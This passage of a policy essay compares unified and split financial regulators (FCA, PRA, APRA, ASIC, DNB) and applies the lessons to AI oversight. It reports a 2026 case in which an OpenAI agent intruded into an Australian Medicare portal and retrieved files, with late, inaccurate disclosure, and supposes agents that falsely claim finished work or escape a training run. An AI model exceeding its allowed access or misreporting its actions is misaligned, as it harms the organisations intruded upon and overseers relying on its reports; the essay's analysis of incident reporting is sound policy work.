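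The FCA's perimeter was a large part of the problem. The FCA had authorised London Capital & Finance for certain activities, but issuing these bonds did not need authorisation. Gloster found that FCA staff had concentrated on the regulated activities, which brought in almost no money, and had not looked at the business as a whole. Meanwhile, the company used its authorised status to reassure investors. Members of the public had warned the FCA about the company, but their warnings did not reach people who would act on them. The FCA had also not trained its staff well enough to spot signs of fraud in a company's accounts.

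This last failing may not show that a conduct regulator lacks prudential skills, because Britain only partly separates the two roles. The PRA supervises only about 1,500 firms, mainly banks and insurers. The FCA is responsible for both conduct and soundness at tens of thousands of smaller firms, so for most of the firms it oversees, it is closer to an integrated supervisor than a specialist one.

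Better regulation might not have prevented all the losses. Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report into the collapse of London Capital* quotes Gloster as saying it was "at the least, possible" that the FCA could have prevented some of the investment. That is a cautious claim, but each new bond added to the harm, so even a late intervention would have protected some investors.

A lab could use a regulator's approval in much the same way. Suppose a safety regulator approved a model after testing it for help with biological weapons, and the lab then advertised a medical chatbot as "government-approved". Patients might reasonably assume someone had checked its medical advice. The conduct regulator would need the power to stop the advertisement, and the safety regulator would need to say plainly what it had tested.

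### How mis-selling helped to sink DSB Bank

Michael Taylor had argued that investigating complaints would not reveal that a bank's whole strategy was reckless. But at DSB Bank, a Dutch lender that failed in October 2009, sales practices were a large part of the strategy.

DSB sold insurance with its loans, which customers paid for in a single lump sum. Michiel Scheltema, a law professor who led the official inquiry into the bank's failure, told the Dutch House of Representatives that much of that sum was commission for DSB, and that most customers would not have suspected how much. Criticism and stricter rules forced the bank to give up this source of income in May 2009, and it had no good replacement ready.

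The bank was therefore losing a source of income while customers complained that it had mis-sold them loans and insurance. On 1 October the activist Pieter Lakeman urged customers to withdraw their savings. Many did, and a court declared the bank bankrupt less than three weeks later. The inquiry thought bankruptcy might have been unavoidable even without Lakeman's appeal, according to DutchNews' *Central bank hammered in report into DSB bank’s bankruptcy* (2010).

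The inquiry directed much of its criticism at DNB, the prudential regulator. It found that DNB should not have given DSB a banking licence in 2005, because the bank's leadership and organisation had too many shortcomings. The founder, Dirk Scheringa, was both chief executive and, indirectly, the only shareholder, and he cared too much about profits and too little about customers. DNB then supervised the bank too laxly and was slow to step in. Officials got involved only in the summer of 2009, by which time reports of mis-selling were widespread.

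DNB, the prudential supervisor, could have seen the danger without a conduct mandate by asking how DSB made its money and whether it could continue to do so. But splitting supervision makes it easier for a prudential supervisor to treat expensive insurance as the other regulator's responsibility, even when, as at DSB, it also threatens the bank's survival.

Complaints about AI products can also reveal safety problems. If customers complained that an AI agent kept claiming to have finished jobs it never started, a conduct regulator might see a defective product and order refunds. A safety regulator would want to know whether the lab's training had rewarded deception, because the same behavior could be dangerous in an agent with access to a power company's computers.

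### Clearer responsibility, with exceptions

Having separate prudential and conduct regulators can make it easier to say who failed. The UK's FSA held both mandates, so the inquiry into the failure of HBOS had to reconstruct how it had divided its attention between them. In Australia, where the mandates are separate, Hayne could criticise ASIC for not enforcing consumer law without first working out whether supervising bank capital had distracted it. The FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, accepted all nine of the recommendations Gloster made to it, and couldn't blame a prudential regulator for missing the fraud at London Capital & Finance.

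Superannuation was an exception, since two agencies shared responsibility for it and neither reliably protected members. Dutch regulators disagreed over Gerrit Zalm, a former finance minister who had been a senior executive at DSB and was then running ABN AMRO. DNB found that he had done nothing wrong at DSB, while the AFM found that he had not been careful enough, according to DutchNews' *AFM report on Zalm too limited* (2010).

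The finance minister, Wouter Bos, asked Scheltema to assess both reports. Scheltema told parliament that the AFM had not taken account of Zalm's other expertise, and Zalm stayed at ABN AMRO. This process was close to what Taylor had wanted and brought the disagreement into the open. But it also gave a politician influence over whether a former finance minister was fit to run a bank that the state had just nationalised.

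Knowing which regulator is at fault doesn't ensure that it improves. Hayne criticised ASIC's enforcement in 2019, a Senate committee criticised it again in 2024, and another committee began examining it in 2026. Hayne also recommended a permanent authority to review ASIC and APRA. The government created one, but a law passed in December 2025 reduced its reviews from every two years to every five, according to the Australian Government's (2026) response to parliament. The IMF's *Australia* (2019) recommended more independence and resources for the regulators, and more openness from the council that coordinates them.

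The head of a regulator may also have left by the time an inquiry reports. Andrew Bailey led the FCA for much of the period that Gloster examined, but he was governor of the Bank of England by the time the report came out.

### Duplicate demands

The dispute over Zalm also supports Clive Briault's objection that two regulators would judge the same managers separately. Australian banks now answer to both APRA and ASIC under one accountability law. If the regulators don't coordinate, a bank may have to explain the same executive's decision twice, to officials with different concerns. Hayne warned that poor coordination would lead to duplicated effort or, worse, regulatory failures.

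Some of that duplication is useful. An executive might be good at managing credit risk but careless about customers, so it is worth having someone check both. Duplication is wasteful when both regulators request the same documents in different formats, or when a firm needs two approvals for a decision that raises only one kind of concern.

In March 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which promotes competition and fair access in payment networks, and move most of its work into the FCA. The government said that payment firms had complained about the time and money it took to deal with three regulators: the PSR, the FCA and the Bank of England. Firms have an interest in having fewer regulators, so their complaints don't prove that the PSR was unnecessary. But the PSR was already a subsidiary of the FCA and shared its offices, which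 made keeping it separate harder to justify.

The merger moves away from specialised regulators but keeps the twin peaks model, because the PRA and FCA remain separate. It mostly simplifies the conduct side, which is also the weak point of Australia's plan for AI. Most of the duplicate demands on a lab in Australia might come from the privacy, consumer and online safety bodies, and a government could reduce them without merging any of those bodies with the safety regulator.

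## What do statistical comparisons of the structures show?

Australia and the Netherlands both had twin peaks in 2008, but their banks fared very differently in the financial crisis. Researchers have looked beyond such pairs by comparing dozens of countries, adjusting statistically for differences such as income. Their results give little support to either one regulator or two, mainly because very few countries divide supervision by objective, and because governments often change the structure after something has gone wrong.

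### How many countries split by objective?

The most detailed count comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. *Financial supervisory architecture* (Calvo, Crisanto and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 82 jurisdictions in 2017 and classified 79 of them.

| Structure | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Sectoral: separate supervisors for banks, insurers and securities firms | 39 |
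| Integrated: one supervisor for everything | 23 |
| Two agencies: one for banks and insurers, another for securities | 9 |
| Twin peaks | 8 |

South Africa, which adopted twin peaks too late for the survey, would have made nine.

In the first three structures, the same body usually checks both a bank's soundness and its treatment of customers. In 43 of the 73 jurisdictions with data on retail banking, the prudential supervisor was also the only conduct supervisor. In about 15%, it had no conduct role. Combining the two objectives is normal, though most countries inherited the arrangement and few seem to have compared it with using separate regulators. Only about a quarter of jurisdictions reported any mechanism for limiting conflicts between an authority's roles, such as assigning the roles to different departments or board members.

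The number of twin peaks countries depends on the definition. Masciandaro and Quintyn (2013), in *The Evolution of Financial Supervision*, found only two among 102 countries just before the 2008 crisis. Calvo and colleagues counted five before the crisis in a smaller sample, but they accepted looser versions, including countries whose conduct agency does not specialise in finance. Most governments would have this looser version for AI, with a general consumer or privacy regulator working alongside a specialist safety body.

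### Turning a structure into a number

The simplest way to compare structures statistically is to score countries with integrated supervision as 1 and all others as 0. *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2006) uses this method, counting a country as integrated if one agency supervised the soundness of banks, insurers and securities firms, regardless of who handled conduct. Australia, with twin peaks, and Britain, with the FSA as its single regulator, therefore both scored 1, so the comparison can't show which structure works better.

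Masciandaro and Quintyn describe a finer method, borrowed from the Herfindahl–Hirschman index that economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. It treats banking, insurance and securities as three equal sectors and divides the power in each among the bodies that supervise it. Each body's share of the total is then squared, and the squares are added up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + …

A country with a single regulator scores 1, because that regulator has all the power. A country where three sectoral supervisors each have a third of the power scores 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33.

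In Australia, for example, APRA and ASIC both oversee banks and insurers, while ASIC alone oversees most securities firms. If the two share banking and insurance equally, APRA has (½ + ½ + 0)/3, or one third of the total, and ASIC has the other two thirds. Australia's score is (1/3)² + (2/3)², or about 0.56.

In a country like France or Italy, one agency supervises banks and insurers for both soundness and conduct, and another covers securities. The shares are again two thirds and one third, so the score is also 0.56. The index measures how concentrated supervision is, but it can't distinguish a split by objective from a split by industry. Masciandaro, Nieto and Quintyn (2009), in *Will They Sing the Same Tune?*, treat a country's supervisory model and its degree of consolidation as separate dimensions. A study that uses only the degree of consolidation provides little evidence about whether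 safety and conduct should share a regulator.

### Better grades for integrated supervisors

Čihák and Podpiera measured the quality of bank supervision by how well countries complied with the Basel Core Principles, an international standard. Assessors, mostly from the IMF and the World Bank, had graded 65 countries on each principle, usually between 2000 and 2002. Converted to numbers, the grades gave each country 30 scores of one to four points, for a total between 30 and 120. Twelve of the countries had integrated supervisors.

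Those twelve countries scored 14.3 points higher on average, but they also tended to be richer and to have better regulation in general. Adjusting for the general quality of regulation reduced the gap to 8.2 points, and adjusting for income instead reduced it to 4.7. Given the variation between countries, a gap of 4.7 points is too small to distinguish from zero.

The results were somewhat better for integration in insurance and securities. Čihák and Podpiera compared four aspects of supervision in each of the three industries across 36 countries. After they adjusted for income, integrated supervisors did better on two aspects in insurance and two in securities. In both industries, one of the two included consumer protection, so there was no sign that merging supervisors had led them to neglect customers.

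However, this evidence is only suggestive. Of the 12 comparisons, one passed the usual 5% significance test and three more passed a looser 10% test. By chance alone, about one of the 12 would be expected to pass the 10% test. Some of the integrated agencies also had no conduct mandate. The standards mostly cover powers, rules and procedures, and a regulator can have all of these and still use them badly, as Britain's FSA did before the 2008 crisis.

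*Integrated financial supervision* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2008), a later study of 84 countries, again found that insurance and securities supervision was better where supervision was more integrated. Among forms of integration, it also found "some support" for twin peaks. This is the most direct statistical evidence for a split by objective, but it rests on very few examples. If Australia and the Netherlands account for most of that evidence, anything else they have in common, such as capable civil services or large pension funds, might explain the result.

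### The 2008 crisis as a test

The financial crisis was a harder test of supervision than compliance grades. In *The economic crisis*, Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013) used data on 102 countries to examine whether the structure and governance of supervision had helped economies withstand it. Consolidated supervision was associated with less economic resilience. An earlier version, *The Economic Crisis* (Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro, 2011), also linked better governance, meaning more independent and accountable supervisors, to less resilience.

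According to Masciandaro and Quintyn, the crisis severely affected 11 of the 15 countries rated highest for governance. In each of the top five, the institutions that failed or needed government help held between 20% and 80% of the sector's assets.

Countries with large, open financial systems had probably modernised their supervisors and were also heavily exposed to the crisis. This is a more plausible explanation than that making supervisors independent and accountable caused banks to fail. Bocconi University's *Financial supervision and central banking improvements which backfired* reports that good public governance and financial liberalisation were also associated with less resilience. Giannone, Lenza and Reichlin (2011) similarly found that countries whose policies favoured liberal credit markets had weaker economic growth in 2008 and 2009. The same pattern might explain the poor results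 of consolidated supervision.

Results from calmer years were different and not very consistent. Masciandaro and Quintyn cite Barth and colleagues, who found no correlation between the number of supervisors and the main features of the banking system in 133 countries in the late 1990s. Eichengreen and Dincer studied 140 countries from 1998 to 2006. They found fewer bad loans and fewer crises where independent supervisors worked outside the central bank, but the results lost statistical significance once they added data from 2008 and 2009.

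One crisis can therefore change the answer. Data from 102 countries affected by the same shock are also much less informative than data from 102 separate crises would be, because banks around the world had bought American mortgage investments and relied on the same funding markets.

### When a crisis determines the structure

Suppose 20 countries all have an integrated supervisor, and supervisory structure makes no difference to how banks perform. Eight countries have a banking crisis. Four of them adopt twin peaks afterwards, while the other 16 countries keep their integrated supervisor. In every crisis country, bad loans rise to 10% of lending and later return to a normal 3%.

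All four twin peaks countries had a crisis, compared with four of the 16 integrated ones, but the crises began before any country had adopted twin peaks, so the structure can't have caused them. After the reform, bad loans fell by seven percentage points in the twin peaks countries and by an average of less than two points elsewhere. This difference isn't good evidence that the reform worked, because the right comparison is with the four crisis countries that didn't reform, where bad loans also fell by seven points.

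Real governments behave rather like the ones in this example. In the survey by Calvo and colleagues, seven of the 19 countries that had a crisis changed their structure, compared with four of the other 60. Sorting the countries by their structure in 2017 instead of before the crisis changes which structures appear to have done badly.

| Structure | Crisis countries, sorted by structure before the crisis | Crisis countries, sorted by structure in 2017 |
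|---|---|---|
| Integrated, in a separate agency | 9 of 15 | 6 of 14 |
| Integrated, in the central bank | 0 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Twin peaks | 1 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Two agencies | 1 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Sectoral | 8 of 46 | 5 of 39 |

By the 2017 labels, a third of the countries whose central bank was the integrated supervisor had a crisis, but none of those crises happened under that structure. Similarly, two of the crises counted under twin peaks happened in countries that had integrated supervisors at the time, one of which was Britain.

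Using the older labels fixes the timing, but the groups still differ by region. Separate integrated agencies were common in Europe, where banks had bought many of the American mortgage investments, whereas many of the sectoral countries were in Africa, Latin America and Asia. The nine crises out of 15 may therefore be due more to European banking than to integrated supervision.

Governments may also choose a structure based on the trouble they expect. The World Bank's *The institutional structures of financial sector supervision* describes a perception that integrated supervisors handle widespread financial distress better. If governments that fear such distress are more likely to merge their supervisors, integrated supervisors will have a worse record even if merging helps.

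Reorganisation usually brings other changes. Masciandaro and Quintyn cite ratings of supervisors in 32 countries before and after reform. Where the reform involved a unified supervisor outside the central bank, the average rating for independence rose from 52 to 65 out of 100, and the rating for accountability rose from 44 to 64. If supervision then improved, the cause might be greater independence rather than the new structure.

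Staffing changes also complicate the comparisons. In the data that Čihák and Podpiera collected for 1996 to 2003, the number of supervisory staff rose by an average of 23% across 61 countries, but by 41% in those that had integrated before 1998. A merged agency might do better than its predecessors just because it has many more examiners. They also found no significant reduction in supervisory staff, so finance ministries have little reason to expect a merger to save money.

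### How large an effect could the data detect?

A study can miss a real effect if it covers too few countries or the countries vary too much. In the bank supervision grades, integrated supervisors had a 4.7-point advantage, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the estimate) of 4.7 points. A true effect would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 13 points, to have an 80% chance of passing the usual significance test. That is like raising a country by one full grade on 13 of the 30 items, a remarkable result for a reorganisation. The data would usually miss a smaller effect, even one large enough to matter.

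The 95% confidence interval runs from integrated supervisors scoring about five points worse to about 14 points better. If the adjustment for income removed the important differences between countries, integration is unlikely to have greatly damaged compliance with banking standards. That is mildly reassuring about mergers across industries, but it doesn't show how twin peaks performs, because the study counted twin peaks as integrated.

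There are hardly enough cases to test twin peaks itself. Of the five countries that had twin peaks before the crisis, one went on to have a crisis, compared with nine of the 21 that had an integrated regulator. If structure made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to twin peaks would occur by chance about a third of the time. Even if all five twin peaks countries had avoided a crisis, there would have been a 9% probability of that result by chance.

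The statistical findings therefore favour neither one regulator nor two. The compliance studies slightly favour integration, the crisis studies tend to count against it, and both mostly measure whether one agency covers several industries. An AI regulator would cover only one industry, so the benefits of treating banks and insurers consistently hardly apply to it.

Comparing individual banks can give more reliable results than comparing countries. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks, while national authorities kept supervising smaller ones day to day. *Supranational supervision*, a study of that change, compared how much capital banks had to hold against loans to the same company. Banks under the central supervisor had to hold more, and local supervisors had been more lenient towards larger banks. But central supervision also made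 the banks' risk models less informative.

Comparing loans to the same borrower removes many of the differences that distort comparisons between countries. The study that used this method compared central with local supervision, so it doesn't show whether prudential and conduct work belong together. Researchers could use a similar method for AI if two regulators handled the same fault in models from several labs, but there are only a handful of labs, so they would again have few cases.

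## Can two regulators share what they know in time?

If safety and conduct have separate regulators, each will often learn things the other needs to know, whether from a lab's logs or from its customers' complaints. Even if the law allows the regulators to share this information, they may do so weeks late or not at all.

### Why officials keep things to themselves

Secrecy law usually makes it a crime to disclose information wrongly, but not to withhold it wrongly. In Britain, for example, an official who wrongly discloses confidential information about a financial firm can go to prison for up to two years. An official who is unsure will therefore ask a lawyer before sharing, which takes time.

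Officials also worry about leaks, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely and harder to trace. Suppose a lab reports a near miss to the safety regulator, which tells the conduct regulator, and the story appears in a newspaper. The lab will blame the safety regulator and will probably disclose less in its next report.

An agency may also withhold information to protect its credit or avoid blame. If it has spent a year building a case, it may not want another agency to announce it first. Passing on a warning creates a dated record that the agency knew about the problem, which is awkward if it has not yet acted.

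Legislation helps least when officials don't know what the other agency needs. For example, a safety examiner who learns that a lab keeps users' conversations for two years might record this as careful monitoring for misuse, while a privacy regulator might see a breach of the law. A duty to share "relevant" information wouldn't help, because the examiner wouldn't know that this was relevant.

### HIH: a warning that nobody had to pass on

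HIH was Australia's second-largest insurer when it collapsed in March 2001, less than three years after the country adopted twin peaks. It had set aside far too little money for future claims, and had bought a rival, FAI, that had done the same. The shortfall may have been as much as A$5.3 billion.

APRA, the prudential regulator, received HIH's solvency figures, while ASIC, the conduct regulator, oversaw whether HIH told its shareholders the truth. The figures HIH gave APRA and those it gave shareholders depended on the same estimates of future claims, so a doubt about either should have applied to both. In September 2000 HIH announced that it would move some of its best business into a joint venture with the German insurer Allianz. Investors needed to know what HIH would have left, and APRA needed to know whether HIH could still pay claims. The deal tied up cash and hastened HIH's collapse.

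APRA and ASIC had signed a memorandum on cooperation, and ASIC's chairman sat on APRA's board, so they had ways to share information. But a case study from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG, 2022) reports that a Royal Commission found APRA had not recognised how serious HIH's position was and had responded too slowly, although it could not have prevented the failure. APRA had also failed to question whether HIH's information was reliable. It could hardly warn ASIC of a danger it hadn't recognised itself, and ASIC had some reason to assume that APRA, as the specialist, was watching the insurer's solvency.

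The shared board member became a problem when ASIC began investigating the collapse. Lawyers advised the government that the ASIC chairman's seat on APRA's board was a technical conflict of interest. That advice persuaded the government to set up the Royal Commission, according to the Australian Treasury's *The HIH Claims Support Scheme*. In 2003 the government replaced APRA's board with full-time executives, which ended the shared membership. Sixteen years later, Hayne thought the two regulators still needed a legal duty to cooperate.

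### Britain's four legal devices

When Britain split the FSA in 2013, Parliament legally required the PRA and the FCA to cooperate. Suppose the FCA, the conduct regulator, plans to make a large bank repay customers £3 billion, and the PRA fears that this could cause the bank to fail.

The first device is a duty to coordinate. The FCA must consult the PRA before doing anything that might seriously harm the PRA's objectives, and each must seek information or advice from the other where appropriate. The duty applies only as far as it is compatible with each regulator's own objectives, and the burden of coordinating must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

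Second, the two must keep a memorandum of understanding that sets out who leads on what and how they will share information. They review it every year, and the Treasury puts it before Parliament. The bank's supervisors at each agency should therefore already know whom to call.

Third, the law makes exceptions, called gateways, to the criminal ban on disclosing confidential information. They allow the FCA to show the PRA the bank's complaint files and the PRA to show the FCA its capital forecasts. Gateways permit disclosure but don't require it, so they are of little use unless the duty to coordinate, or good sense, leads a regulator to share.

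Finally, if the two still disagree, the PRA can direct the FCA not to act. It can do so only if it believes that the action might threaten the stability of the financial system, or cause the bank to fail in a way that would harm the system, and that a direction is necessary to avoid this. The PRA must normally publish the direction. The FCA has no matching power over the PRA.

There is little evidence on how well this works. The two regulators ran a joint investigation after a computer failure in 2012 locked millions of Royal Bank of Scotland customers out of their accounts, and they fined the bank £56 million in 2014. They also jointly investigated TSB after it botched a move to a new computer system in 2018, and fined it nearly £49 million in 2022. So they can pool evidence about a widely reported failure. We can infer much less from these cases about whether one regulator would tell the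 other about a problem that only it had noticed.

The regulators' annual reviews of the memorandum have been broadly favourable, as one would expect of self-assessments. The PRA has apparently never used its power to stop the FCA from acting. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because real conflicts are rare or because the FCA changes its plans when the PRA objects in private.

An AI safety regulator could use a narrower version of the same power. If a conduct regulator wanted to publish a decision that explained how to hijack an AI agent, the safety regulator could delay publication until the lab had fixed the fault. The power should expire after a set period, because otherwise a lab could keep its customers uninformed by never fixing the fault.

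### The Medicare intrusion, day by day

The best test so far of how quickly governments share information about AI came in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian Medicare website. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs.

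The dates below come mostly from documents tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from press accounts collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in some accounts) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| July | Other OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI starts reviewing past agent activity |
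| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare intrusion |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the government's cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have now heard |
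| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Albanese has made the intrusion public |

The centre of government learned of the intrusion about 93 days after it happened. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done, and for at least another 29 it knew but did not disclose it. The last nine days were due to delay within the government.

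*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman never mentioned the breaches.

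OpenAI's report was inaccurate as well as late. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but in its public account at the end of September it acknowledged that the agent had retrieved some. OpenAI also decided for itself which agencies to tell. It didn't tell the health statistics institute until 24 September, because it thought that episode fell below its unpublished disclosure thresholds. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

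Some facts are still disputed. The Record, a cyber security news site, found that the portal had allowed guest access since 2025, so the agent may have been partly following instructions in the site's own code. Marles said the information was aggregated and has since been published, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026). The harm was small, but officials could not have known that on the day the email arrived.

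### What the official review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the case, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but these weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Nobody was sure how new this one was, so the government was slow to consider what it meant for policy and regulation. The review called for better information sharing between technical agencies, other agencies and the cyber coordinator.

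The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The third is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents by a deadline. Others are to exchange staff with frontier labs and to have the AI Safety Institute work out what capacity it needs. Agencies in charge of national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI changes the hazards they prepare for, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The review also raised the possibility of a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

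The fourth recommendation would make it harder for two regulators to share information. It asks the government to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes as "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". The existing rules restrict what Australia's cyber agencies may do with information that companies give them voluntarily, so that companies can ask for help without fearing that their request will become evidence against them. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to be candid, but it could also stop a safety regulator from telling a privacy regulator about an offence. One compromise would let the safety regulator tell the conduct regulator that an incident happened, but bar the use of the lab's own report as evidence. The conduct regulator could then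 use its own powers to demand the logs.

### Who would have heard under one regulator, and under two?

If Australian law had already required labs to report such incidents within 72 hours of learning about them, OpenAI's notice would have been due by 15 August, because it had documented the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI actually wrote 26 days after that deadline.

If one regulator had covered both safety and conduct, a duty officer could have sent the notice to both teams that morning. The safety team would have asked whether OpenAI's agents still had live internet access, and the conduct team whether the files contained anyone's medical details.

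With two regulators, the notice would have gone to the safety regulator. White reports that Australia also plans to have companies notify its new AI regulator. The privacy commissioner would have heard only if someone referred the case, and the safety regulator might have seen no reason to refer it because OpenAI reported no access to personal information. The correction about credentials would have mattered a great deal to the commissioner, since a stolen password can open other records. A safety regulator would need to forward both the first notice and the correction.

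The choice between one regulator and two might thus have changed the privacy commissioner's wait by a few days, or by much more if nobody made the referral. A reporting deadline would have saved almost four weeks under either design. Neither would have shortened the first 55 days, which depended on OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI believes its current systems would catch such activity and alert staff at once.

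Neither design would have guaranteed that Services Australia was told promptly, although only it could fix the flaw in its own server. A reporting law should require the lab to tell the victim as well as the regulator.

### One accident, four clocks

American states already have deadlines for reporting AI incidents, or soon will, but the deadlines and the recipients of the reports differ. For example, a lab might discover at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent has escaped from a training run, disrupted a hospital's computers and copied patient records, and that a patient has been injured as a result. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act should both cover this incident, because it involves a loss of control that injured someone.

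| Who must be told | By whom | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or another public safety body, if people are in imminent danger (California) | The lab | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March |
| New York's AI office in the Department of Financial Services | The lab | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The lab | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |
| Federal health department, if the breach affects at least 500 patients | The hospital | 60 days from its own discovery | Friday 30 April, if it finds out the same day |

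New York could therefore be questioning the lab 12 days before the lab had to tell California's emergency office about the incident, even if the lab were based in San Francisco. The privacy deadline is the longest, and it depends on the hospital finding out. Neither state's AI law requires the lab to tell a consumer or privacy regulator. California lets its emergency office pass reports to other agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but doesn't require it to.

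The Medicare intrusion itself probably wouldn't have triggered California's reporting deadline, because nobody was hurt. The threshold for reporting can therefore matter more than the number of hours allowed.

Short deadlines produce incomplete reports. The usual solution is a brief first notice followed by updates, which suits AI incidents because a lab may need weeks to search its logs. A 72-hour notice need only describe what the lab knows, what it doesn't know and whether the AI agent is still running.

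### Why AI information is harder to pass around

Bank supervisors mostly protect commercial secrets and try not to frighten depositors. AI regulators would have some secrets that are dangerous in themselves.

Results from tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons may be classified. Most of a conduct regulator's staff would lack security clearances, which can take months to obtain. Even saying that a model failed a certain test might reveal what the government is worried about. The conduct regulator might then approve a lab's claim that its model is "safe for everyone" without knowing that another part of government had evidence against it.

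Trade secrets are another obstacle to sharing. Only a few labs compete at the frontier, so removing a company's name from a document does little to hide whose training method it describes. Labs would object to sending these documents to a general consumer agency, particularly one with weaker security or broader disclosure duties under freedom of information law.

Reports of a weakness can also help attackers. OpenAI's email explained roughly how its agent had made the Medicare server carry out instructions, and Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness. If a central office had forwarded the email to a dozen agencies on the first morning, any copy could have leaked while the weakness remained.

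Regulators can avoid much of this problem by sharing a warning without the technical details. The safety regulator might tell the conduct regulator that an email assistant can leak users' files, that the lab expects to fix it by Friday, and that customers should turn off one feature until then. This would protect customers without revealing how the leak works. But whoever writes the warning has to know what the conduct regulator would want in it.

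A privacy regulator would also have good reason to keep users' conversations confidential by limiting which safety examiners can read them in a lab's logs.

### Which remedies would help?

A single intake point would save labs work during an emergency, because a lab could report an incident once and the right agencies would receive the notice together. The EU's Digital Omnibus proposes one for several existing kinds of cyber and data breach report. But agencies could still learn of an incident late if staff don't check the intake point often enough, as at Services Australia, where staff checked one once a day.

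Automatic referral is the best remedy when officials at one regulator don't recognise what matters to the other. The law could require the safety regulator to forward certain kinds of report within 24 hours, such as any incident involving personal data or children, without first judging whether they were serious. The conduct regulator would forward complaints about AI agents that lied, evaded restrictions or acted without permission. If the categories are too broad, though, each regulator will send the other more minor cases than it can handle. There are few frontier labs, so the number of incident reports should be manageable, but the complaints would need sorting.

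Joint examination teams go further. The European Central Bank supervises large banks through teams that combine its own staff with national supervisors, who see the same files and interview the same managers. A safety examiner and a privacy examiner visiting a lab together could settle in an afternoon questions that might take their agencies a month to resolve by letter. Joint teams are expensive, but they are much more practical for a handful of labs than for thousands of financial firms.

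Seconding staff for a year or two is cheaper and mostly helps each agency learn what the other needs. A former privacy investigator on the safety team would notice the two-year chat logs. The Australian review recommended exploring secondments with the labs, which would teach officials about the technology but wouldn't connect one regulator to another.

Britain's competition, privacy and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. Its members compare plans, do joint research and have run a service that answers companies' questions about overlapping rules. The forum has no legal powers, so it can't settle a dispute or order a member to share a file. AISI, which does the government's safety testing, isn't a member. Such a forum is useful for agreeing on common definitions and contact lists in advance, but it is poorly suited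 to handling an AI agent that is loose on the internet.

Automatic referral between the regulators with a deadline, backed by a small joint team for each lab, seems the strongest combination because it depends least on officials choosing to share information.

### Messages also get lost inside one agency

Merging the regulators would remove the legal barrier between them and give both teams the same boss, but it would not ensure that they shared information. Teams within BaFin exchanged information poorly over Wirecard, and the FCA received warnings from the public about London Capital & Finance that did not reach the staff who could act on them.

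A merged AI regulator would also keep some internal barriers on purpose. It would have to limit access to classified test results, so most of its consumer staff couldn't read them. It might also keep near-miss reports from its investigators so that labs would keep sending them. It would therefore need its own referral rules and deadlines, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether staff followed them, because it wouldn't have to put memorandums between its departments before a parliament.

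## Would a split let labs choose the easier regulator?

A clean split between safety and conduct wouldn't let labs choose the easier regulator. Critics of having several regulators often worry that firms will pick the most lenient one, but that kind of regulatory arbitrage is possible only if at least two regulators have the same job and answering to one excuses a firm from answering to the other. A lab that disliked its safety regulator couldn't ask the conduct regulator to test its models instead, just as an Australian bank can't swap APRA for ASIC.

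Firms can also recast an activity so that it falls under a different rule. London Capital & Finance, for example, raised its money through bonds it could issue without authorisation. Firms can instead move to another jurisdiction, as some American business did while two agencies argued over whether new products were securities or futures. A firm can try either even if its country has only one regulator.

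### Countrywide changes its regulator

American banks can choose between a national and a state charter, each with its own supervisors. Until 2011 they could also become thrifts, savings institutions that focus on mortgages, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In 2006 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the national bank owned by the mortgage lender Countrywide, and the Federal Reserve supervised Countrywide itself.

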